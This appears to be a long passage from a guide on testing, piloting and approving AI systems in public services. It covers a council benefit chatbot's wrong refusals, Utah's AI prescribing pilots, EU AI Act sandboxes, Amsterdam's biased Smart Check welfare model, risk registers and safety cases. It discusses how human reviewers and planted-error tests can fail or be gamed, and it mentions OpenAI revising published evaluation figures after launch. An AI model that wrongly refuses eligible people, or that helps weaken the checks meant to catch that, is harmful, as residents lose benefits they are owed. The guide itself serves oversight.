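The council can start a shadow run before the supplier has repaired the assistant, because no resident will see its answers. Suppose residents email 2,000 benefit questions a month. Officers answer them as usual, and the assistant also drafts an answer to each. A senior officer then marks both answers against the full benefit rules without knowing which one the assistant wrote.

The officers must not see the drafts before they reply. Otherwise they might copy the assistant's mistakes, and the two sets of answers would agree for the wrong reason.

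The comparison would measure the officers' error rate, which the council has never done. Comparing rates of rare mistakes takes a long time. If officers give a wrong refusal in 3 answers out of 1,000 and the assistant in 1 out of 1,000, the council would need about 7,800 questions, or four months of email, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A shorter run can still expose common faults, such as a topic the assistant always gets wrong.

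Shadow runs work better for a tool that sorts applications than for a chat assistant. A sorting tool produces one output per case, which staff can compare with their own decision. When a chat assistant drafts a question such as "Do you receive a pension?", nobody answers, so the conversation ends there. The run also cannot show whether a resident would have believed a wrong refusal and given up.

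Real emails contain details of illness, debt and family trouble, so the council kept them out of its test environment. To use them in a shadow run, it needs a lawful basis, the same protection as in the live service, and a date for deleting the copies.

The marking may also show that an officer wrongly refused someone. The council should contact that resident, even though the run was not meant to change any decisions. The comparison stays sound if the council waits until the senior officer has marked both answers.

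### Safeguards for a pilot

If the supplier fixes the assistant and the new version meets the limit in a fresh test, the council could let it handle 1,000 real conversations during office hours, with officers reading each one the same day.

Residents should know before they type anything that the assistant is on trial and may be wrong. Their consent means little if the alternative is a three-week wait for an officer, so the ordinary service has to stay just as quick for people who decline.

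Residents who agree to use the assistant may be more confident with computers than those who decline. If the council compared the two groups, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the assistant or from the residents themselves. It can avoid this by randomly assigning 2,000 volunteers, half to the assistant and half to an officer, and checking a month later how many eligible people in each half have applied. The result would still hold only for residents willing to use the assistant.

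The council should write its stopping rules before the pilot begins, for the same reason that it set its limits before testing. A single disclosure of another person's appointment could end the pilot at once. The council might also stop the pilot at the third wrong refusal in 1,000 conversations. An assistant with a wrong-refusal rate exactly at the 0.1 per cent limit would trigger that rule about 8 per cent of the time, and one as faulty as the version that failed the tests would trigger it about 76 per cent of the time. The rule would therefore miss nearly a quarter of such faulty assistants, so it cannot replace the earlier tests.

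The council also needs a way to undo mistakes, which is hard because a wrong refusal in a chat leaves no formal decision to reverse. The council has to contact the resident, so it should ask volunteers for a telephone number. It should also agree beforehand to treat a late claim as if it had arrived on the day of the chat, as far as benefit law allows.

### Utah's acne pilot

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review on 5 October 2026, describes a staged release with far higher stakes than a booking service. The US state of Utah has let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. It serves adults whose acne is not severe, and it can choose only from approved treatments that patients put on their skin.

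The supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

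The state's own account is stricter in some respects and looser in others. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. A company may apply to move to the next stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95 per cent of cases and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and in the last stage they audit at least 10 per cent each month.

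The difference between the two accounts matters because a count alone does not measure performance. If physicians found no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. The 95 per cent requirement does test performance, but a trivial disagreement about a cream counts the same as a dangerous one. Because doctors also disagree with each other, the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

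Auditing a sample of prescriptions can easily miss rare harm. If the AI wrote five harmful prescriptions in a month and physicians audited a random tenth of all its prescriptions, they would have about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. Patients and pharmacists would have to report the rest. Under the state's rules, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review.

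The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with two other parties, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months. It forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and states that Utah does not endorse the product. A state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

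None of the stages compares the AI's patients with similar people who see a doctor. The pilot can therefore show whether physicians accept the AI's choices, but not whether patients' skin clears up sooner.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows why it matters which cases are counted together. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which Michelle Mello lists the pilot's safeguards, including physician checks of the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state originally let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions, so 240 renewals for blood pressure and 10 for depression could have loosened the checks on both. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy staff have since changed the rule to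 require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

That pilot has advanced slowly. After about three months, physicians were still approving every renewal, and the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Postponing them is understandable, but it means a regulator has to decide whether to loosen the checks without knowing how much patients benefit. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter about the pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

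### Sandboxes and real-world tests under EU law

Utah's scheme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises the development or trial of a system for a limited time. Engineers also use the word "sandbox" for the closed settings in which they test agents, but those are different. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. The 2026 amendments postponed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley.

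In an EU sandbox, the provider and the national authority agree on a plan. The authority gives guidance, supervises the work and can suspend it if nobody can reduce a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence that the system complies with the Act. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith is not fined under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others.

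A new paragraph, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox for certain systems, mainly products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Smaller companies get priority. The European Commission must also write detailed rules so that national sandboxes work alike, and it published a draft in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

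It is uncertain whether providers will want to take part. Ahern (2025), a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, points out that participation is voluntary and that an EU sandbox, unlike Utah's, can't relax the law during the trial. Completing one also doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies, whereas following a harmonised standard does. Providers may also worry about confidentiality, or look for the country with the most convenient sandbox.

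Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Its main conditions are:

- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority and gets its approval. Thirty days of silence count as approval unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, which the provider can extend by up to six more.
- Participants give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, without a reason and without suffering for it. Law enforcement has a limited exception.
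- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive appropriate protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- Staff can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- After a serious incident, the provider reports it and immediately reduces the risk, or else suspends or ends the test.

The original article covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that the amendments extended real-world testing beyond those uses, and that a new Article 60a covers products regulated by the separate laws in Section B of Annex I, such as those on vehicles and aircraft. The new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

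These conditions cover consent, stopping and reversal, which are three of the safeguards in the council's pilot. Article 60 does not require a comparison group, so a provider can comply with it and still not know whether the system does better than the staff it would replace. Consent is harder to obtain fairly when people need something from the organisation running the test. Someone applying for rent money may agree to anything that seems likely to speed up the payment.

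### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system on real benefit applicants in 2023, before the AI Act became law. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of those investigations, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

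From 2019, the city developed an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the algorithm to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to perform better than the caseworkers. According to one internal document, Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and reduce the number of people facing debt collection by up to 125.

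The city's data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. For each new application, it combined 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, into a risk score. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation. The team left out gender, nationality and age, though other inputs could still act as stand-ins for them. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs.

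The training data had two weaknesses. Caseworkers had decided whom to investigate and what counted as worth investigating, so the model could learn their prejudices. The data also overrepresented cases labelled "investigation worthy". These made up more than half the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the code and had the city run tests for it.

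### The run without consequences

The city first did a shadow run of the model on past applications, made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged and recorded whether each flag was justified, with no consequences for the applicants.

The model showed a strong bias. It was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

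The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers' mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. The city was therefore choosing between two biased processes whose errors affected different people.

### Why the fairness measures disagree

Whether the first model was unfair, and to whom, depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

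| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Error rate among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The first three rows are connected:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × error rate among those flagged

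The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.33% of those flags were mistakes, so it wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. It flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were mistakes, so it wrongly flagged 13.69% of all Dutch applicants (the table gives 13.70% because of rounding). A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, but a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged because the model flagged them so much more often.

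Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged (the third row). It reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and that this burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected the error rate among those flagged because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency rather than the overall effect on vulnerable people.

The choice is defensible, but it leaves another inequality. Dividing the third row by the fourth shows that about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with about 53 per cent of the Dutch. Suppose the city cancelled non-Dutch flags at random until 41.07 per cent of that group remained flagged. The error rate among those flagged would stay at 33.33 per cent, so the share of the whole group wrongly flagged would fall to about 13.7 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants.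 Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

No adjustment can remove every gap at once while the two groups differ in the share of cases worth investigating, unless the model makes no wrong flags. A city therefore has to decide which inequality it is prepared to leave. In the example above, the gaps in the first, third and fourth rows shrink and the gap in the second stays the same, although investigators would miss some applications with real errors. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

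The underlying shares may also be unreliable. Caseworkers and investigators decided which applications were worth investigating, so a bias in their judgement would make one group look more suspect than it was.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among applications with nothing wrong. This weakened the model's link between suspicion and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

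After reweighting, the share wrongly flagged was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct the other gaps. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

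The city was nevertheless optimistic. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it says that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had asked the city to drop the experiment.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias had reversed, so that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had built the system to reduce them, and the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed.

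The Pulitzer Center article reports that Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs, told Amsterdam's council at the end of November, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing.

### What the trial caught

The pilot cast doubt on two earlier test results: that the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and that it was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city had designed the correction after seeing the results of the first run, so it needed new applications to get fresh evidence about the corrected model.

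The city might have found these problems without a live pilot by running the corrected model on the applications arriving in spring 2023 and acting on none of its flags. Counting the flags would have revealed the rise in investigations within weeks. Having investigators re-examine the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants, as they had done before, would probably have revealed the reversed bias as well. The case is therefore a strong argument for repeating a shadow run after every major correction, and a weaker one for pilots.

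The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low, since the pilot's wrong flags far outnumbered its misses when compared with earlier results. A model trained on cases of which half were suspicious will tend to flag too many ordinary ones. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the difference between women and men may be due to chance. Suppose, using invented counts, that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 144 women and 118 men. The rate of wrong flags would be 22 per cent higher for women than for men, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 52 per cent higher. The real interval could be narrower or wider. A pilot of this size can more easily show that equal treatment is unproven than measure how unequal the treatment is.

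### What the lost comparison cost

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application at the same time. The city's register entry may explain the disagreement, since it describes an enforcement officer who checked the model's label before any investigation began. Such a check protects applicants from some mistakes, but an officer who has seen the label does not decide independently.

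Without that comparison, nobody can say whether women and Dutch nationals fared worse under the model than they would have under caseworkers that summer. Caseworkers had earlier made more mistakes about the same two groups. The model may have introduced a new bias, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The investigators who decided which flags were wrong may also have judged some groups differently.

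The city could have sent a random half of the applications through the old screening, or asked caseworkers to screen a random sample without seeing the model's labels. Either comparison would have taken staff time, but it would have been a small addition to a project that cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, by the city's own rough estimate.

### How far the journalists' figures can be trusted

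European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, but they found no sign that anyone had altered them, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

A more serious problem is that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantially the same. The broad pattern, including the reversal, is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

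The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or nationality, so they cannot show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting could leave such combinations unprotected.

### Whether stopping counts as success

The trial worked as a safeguard because the city looked for bias, found it, published enough for outsiders to check, and stopped after three months. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. If an organisation never stops a pilot, it is probably not using pilots to make decisions.

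The trial succeeded but harmed some applicants, who went through unjustified investigations to produce evidence that a second shadow run could mostly have provided. It was less successful as an experiment, because it did not establish which process was fairer. Stopping the trial also did not remove bias from the city's decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had in effect chosen to return to caseworkers whose screening it had itself found to be biased.

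That objection does not show that the city should have continued. The city had evidence that the model did not meet its main aims, and de Koning himself said that it could not definitely rule out discrimination. But the same demand for evidence applies to the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times.

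## Reducing risks, recording what remains and deciding on release

The council's assistant failed its first test. Before residents use it, the council has to reduce the risk, test the changed system and record the risk that remains. Someone with enough authority must then decide whether to accept that risk.

### The order of controls

A control is more dependable when nobody has to remember to use it. For the wrong refusals, the council should therefore consider its options in this order:

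1. Change or drop the use. The assistant could stop discussing who qualifies and only book appointments.
2. Build in protection. The council could put the savings limit and the pension exemption on the same web page, and the supplier could make the assistant ask about every exemption before it answers.
3. Warn and train. The chat window could say that only an officer can decide a claim.

The warning banner is the cheapest option and the least effective. The retired resident believed the wrong answer she was given because it was on the council's own website. The banner would appear in all 40,000 monthly conversations, few of which contain a wrong refusal, and people soon stop reading a message like that.

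The option at the top of the list isn't always the best. An assistant that never discussed eligibility would avoid wrongly turning anyone away, but it also couldn't tell residents about help they hadn't thought of claiming. The council decides that residents would lose too much this way, so it turns to built-in protection.

EU law applies much the same order to providers of high-risk systems. Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have. For example, a council without a statistician could not use a control that needs one.

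The UK government sorts the options differently: avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to a third party or accept it. If the supplier takes on the financial risk by agreeing to compensate the council for every wrong refusal, the resident still goes without her benefit. Srivastava therefore forbids assessors to record a transferred or accepted risk as a reduction in harm. According to the UK guidance, teams often overlook another option, which is to plan a quick response for when the harm happens.

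The council settles on these controls for its six hazards:

| Hazard | Control |
|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | All exemptions on one page, questions about each exemption, and a caseworker's check |
| Outdated deadline | The assistant reads the live web page instead of a nightly copy |
| False confirmation | The software finds the appointment in the calendar before it displays a confirmation |
| Disclosure of an appointment | The assistant's account cannot retrieve one until the user has proved who they are |
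| Less accurate answers to halting English | The assistant repeats the circumstances it has understood and offers an officer |
| Routine answer to someone facing eviction | Words such as "bailiff" bring up an emergency number and alert an officer |

### Why human review gets too much credit

The chat software holds back every "does not qualify" answer until a caseworker has checked it against the full rules. The caseworker may still miss more than a few mistakes.

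In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, a human check was not enough to make the system meet its aims. By the city's account, an officer checked each of the model's labels, yet investigations increased and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. These totals don't measure how many wrong flags the officers stopped.

A reviewer can fail because the draft looks convincing, the queue is long or the one fact that matters is not on the screen. Srivastava argues that a person's involvement is not in itself a control. He would count review as a control only after testers had planted errors among the work at a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewers caught, how often they intervened wrongly and how fast they passed problems on. If reviewers cannot block or reverse an action, he treats the claim that they provide oversight as refuted. He acknowledges that planted-error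 tests are expensive and that teams can game them.

His proposal separates four levels of assurance, which the caseworker's check could pass through like this:

- Present: the written procedure tells caseworkers to check refusals.
- Designed: a reviewer confirms that the software cannot send a refusal without approval.
- Observed: a test shows that caseworkers catch enough of the wrong drafts.
- Verified: someone independent of the team confirms that evidence.

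Adding a second checker may help less than the council expects. Suppose one caseworker misses 10 per cent of wrong drafts and a colleague misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 2 per cent. But if the same convincing drafts mislead them both, they could jointly miss as many as 10 per cent, which is no better than the first caseworker checking alone.

### The retest

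The council tests the changed assistant with 6,000 new simulated residents. The assistant drafts 300 answers saying that someone does not qualify, of which 15 are wrong. Caseworkers handle the 300 drafts as they would in the live service, correcting 14 of the wrong ones and approving the other.

One wrong refusal in 6,000 conversations would mean about 7 a month at full use. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 0.079 per cent, or 32 a month. This is below the 0.1 per cent limit, so the assistant passes, but only narrowly, because a second wrong refusal would have raised the bound to about 0.105 per cent.

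The system passes only because caseworkers catch wrong drafts. Without them, an error rate of 15 in 6,000 would lead to about 100 wrong refusals a month, over the limit of 40. The changes to the web page and the questions may have helped, but the drop in the error rate from 12 in 3,000 to 15 in 6,000 could easily be chance.

To keep wrong refusals down to 40 a month, caseworkers must catch at least 60 of those 100. They caught 93 per cent in the test, but it included only 15 wrong drafts, so the true figure could be as low as 72 per cent. Errors may also be harder to catch in live work. At full use, caseworkers would review about 2,000 drafts a month. At six minutes each, that would take 200 hours, which is more than one person works in a month. A caseworker who approved every draft unread would still be right 19 times out of 20, so a manager who looked only at speed and complaints might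 not notice.

The council therefore plants 20 wrong drafts in the queue each month, addressed to invented residents so that no real person receives one. If caseworkers catch fewer than 16, managers have to investigate. A team whose true catch rate had fallen to 60 per cent would catch fewer than 16 in about 95 per cent of months.

### Inherent, residual and overall residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before counting the effect of the controls. For wrong refusals, it is about 160 a month, the rate in the first test. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls, here about 7 wrong refusals a month and possibly as many as 32. Overall residual risk is the residual risk from all the system's hazards combined.

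Srivastava classifies the seriousness of a hazard by its inherent risk, so a good control doesn't move it into a less serious class. This is sensible because controls can stop working. If both caseworkers are ill and a manager switches off the hold to clear the queue, residents face a risk much closer to the original one. He also requires assessors to record residual risk as an upper bound or state that they can't estimate it, since readers may read a blank as zero.

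The AI Act's separate requirement for overall residual risk guards against small risks adding up. Suppose the council had stopped work on each hazard as soon as it affected fewer than 40 residents a month. Wrong refusals might cost up to 32 residents money, outdated deadlines up to 35 and false confirmations up to 38. Each hazard would pass, but together they could affect up to 105 residents a month, so the assistant would fail if the council had set an overall limit of 60.

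The new controls reduce the number of residents who could lose money. The assistant makes no mistakes in 300 tests on deadlines and 300 on bookings, so the upper bound on each error rate is about 1 per cent. If, each month, residents ask about deadlines 1,000 times and make 800 bookings while the calendar is slow or failing, up to 10 could lose money through deadline mistakes and up to 8 through booking mistakes. Adding the 32 from wrong refusals gives a total of 50.

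Expected losses add up like this even when several hazards share a cause, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. If some residents suffer more than one of these faults, the number of people affected would be lower, between 32 and 50. The calculation works only for harms of the same kind, so the council has to judge a disclosed appointment separately from a lost payment.

A monthly average also gives little information about the worst week. Srivastava asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for every high-consequence hazard. For the council, this might be a faulty update on a Friday evening, which could affect more than 3,000 conversations before staff return on Monday. The caseworkers' check would hold the refusals unless the update also changed how the software recognises them.

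### Harm from a system that works as intended

All these figures count failures. Srivastava keeps a separate entry for harm from behaviour that meets every requirement. When the system behaves correctly there is no failure to count, so the formula is shorter than his one for failures:

expected loss = probability that correct behaviour causes harm × average severity of that harm

Accuracy tests can't supply either number, because they detect mistakes and the assessor needs evidence about what happens to people. Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer service agent that issues refunds. In the example, nobody has data on harm from the refund policy itself, so he records that risk as unknown.

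The council's entry might concern its telephone line. If the assistant works well, managers may move staff off the phones, and residents without internet access would then wait longer and claim later. The council would have to compare telephone waiting times, and the number of claims from people who phone or visit, before and after launch, because it could not detect this problem from the chats, even if all six thousand were perfect. The head of customer services should own this risk, because the head of the benefits service doesn't run the telephone line.

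### The register entry

The council's full entry for wrong refusals reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant tells an eligible resident that they do not qualify |
| Harm | The resident never applies, loses perhaps £3,000 and may fall behind with the rent |
| Known causes | The search misses an exemption, the assistant does not ask about it, or its rules are out of date |
| Inherent risk | About 160 a month (12 in 3,000 conversations) |
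| Controls | All exemptions on one page, questions about each exemption, and a caseworker's approval of every answer that someone does not qualify |
| Evidence | Retest with 6,000 new simulated residents: 1 wrong refusal. Caseworkers caught 14 of 15 wrong drafts. In 20 extra conversations for each exemption, the assistant missed none more than once. The file includes the failed first test and the version numbers |
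| Residual risk | About 7 a month, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.079 per cent, or 32 a month |
| Limit | 0.1 per cent, or 40 a month. Met |
| Still unknown | Whether real residents describe their circumstances as the simulated ones did, and whether caseworkers catch as many errors when they are busy |
| Owner | Head of the benefits service |
| Acceptance | Chief executive, 1 February 2027, for a pilot of 1,000 conversations. Full use needs a second signature |
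| Expiry | 30 April 2027 |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, the benefit rules change, the assistant gets a new task, caseworkers catch fewer than 16 of 20 planted errors, or a monthly check of 1,000 conversations finds three wrong refusals |

The acceptance lasts only three months because wrong refusals are hard to notice. Under Srivastava's monitoring rules, a serious hazard goes into the strictest tier if the harm may begin before anyone detects it. For that tier, he suggests a daily check of warning signs, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the controls and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. He offers these intervals as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

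Not every change should send the council back to the beginning. Srivastava proposes deciding from the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the part that changed:

| Dependence of the evidence on that part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

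The council's retest depends critically on the language model, so a major new version would invalidate the result, and the council could no longer say that the assistant met its limit. A new colour for the chat window would not affect the result. One weakness of the scheme, which Srivastava acknowledges, is that his table does not cover many small patches that can add up to a different system. Another is that someone has to decide whether an update is minor, and a supplier that wants to avoid a retest has a reason to say it is.

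### What each form of record can leave out

A risk register is a working list. Other records serve different readers, who can each miss something important:

| Record | Contents | Main readers | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Each risk with its score, controls, owner and remaining risk | The project team and its managers | How the team reached a score, and any risk nobody entered |
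| Risk management file | All the records and other documents that risk management produces | Auditors and regulators | One bad result among hundreds of pages |
| System card | A published summary of a system's uses, data, test results and known weaknesses | Buyers, researchers and the public | Tests the publisher left out, and changes since publication |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whoever approves the release | Evidence against the conclusion |

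The UK government supplies a workbook for recording risks, but lets teams keep an existing register if people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners in it. This sets a low standard, because a team could meet it by entering "wrong refusals, caseworker check, head of benefits" without any evidence.

The evidence belongs in the risk management file. CEN and CENELEC include the test plan in this file, which lets an auditor check whether the team set its pass mark before seeing the results.

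System cards are the record outsiders are most likely to see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them for their leading models, and Meta has published 22 on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. The cards have no common format, which makes products hard to compare. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each known safety hazard an identification number, as security specialists do with software flaws, so that a buyer can check whether the developer has fixed that hazard.

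The figures in a published record can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had raised some results for its GPT-6 Astra model and was still changing others after launch. A developer may have good reasons to correct a figure, but a council that chose a product based on the old one needs to know about the change. A card should therefore carry a date and a list of revisions, and the buyer should keep a copy.

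### Safety cases and the danger of paper safety

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case adds something that a register lacks, the reasoning that connects evidence to a conclusion. The council's might begin like this:

- Claim: with the caseworkers' check, the assistant wrongly refuses no more than 1 resident in 1,000 conversations.
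- Evidence: one wrong refusal in 6,000 simulated conversations.
- Argument: the simulated residents ask similar questions to real ones, and caseworkers will be as careful in live work as they were in the test.

Writing the argument out like this makes its weak step easy to see. The evidence is a count, but the argument rests on two assumptions that nobody has checked with real residents. The person approving the release can ask for a pilot to test them. Feakins and colleagues object to a published safety case for an AI system because it supports a claim with evidence but leaves out the argument connecting the two.

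Their wider complaint is that AI developers write safety cases too late. In aviation, they say, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Many safety cases for advanced AI rest mainly on tests in which a finished model showed no dangerous behaviour. A case written only to justify a launch can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

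The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further and suggests that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes good practice but doesn't show that people who set out to argue for safety will look hard for evidence against it. The council can reduce this problem by asking its independent reviewer to write a page on how the argument could be wrong, and giving it to the chief executive with the case.

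### Who signs, and on what terms

The person who accepts the risk should not be the person who ran the tests or the one whose service gains from the launch. For the council, this rules out the project manager and the head of the benefits service. The chief executive can sign if the risk is within the limits that elected councillors voted for.

Srivastava gives the approver five choices:

| Decision | What it would mean for the council |
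|---|---|
| Deploy | Open the assistant to all residents until the approval expires |
| Restrict | Allow a limited use under stated conditions |
| Escalate | Ask the councillors, because the risk exceeds what the chief executive may accept |
| Remediate | Send the assistant back for repair and retesting, as after the first test |
| Stop | Withdraw it, for a time or permanently |

The chief executive restricts the assistant to the pilot of 1,000 conversations. A small pilot limits how many people a fault can reach, but it does not protect the residents who take part. Srivastava therefore requires a restricted release to have a tested control that blocks any serious harm that has not been ruled out. In the council's pilot, the caseworkers' check is the control that blocks wrong refusals.

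Conditions need an end date and somebody to enforce them. Otherwise a pilot can become permanent because nobody remembers to make the next decision. The council's approval lapses on 30 April, and the assistant then goes offline unless someone signs again.

The approver also has to be able to refuse release in practice. If the council has already closed its enquiry desk and signed a contract with a heavy cancellation fee, the chief executive will find it very hard to refuse, even with the authority to do so. The old service should therefore keep running until after the decision, and the contract should let the council leave without penalty if the assistant fails its tests.

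Large AI developers have their own procedures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, so the advisers cannot stop a release themselves. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company still slowed that model's release to add safety testing, after deciding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the framework's critical threshold.

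### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

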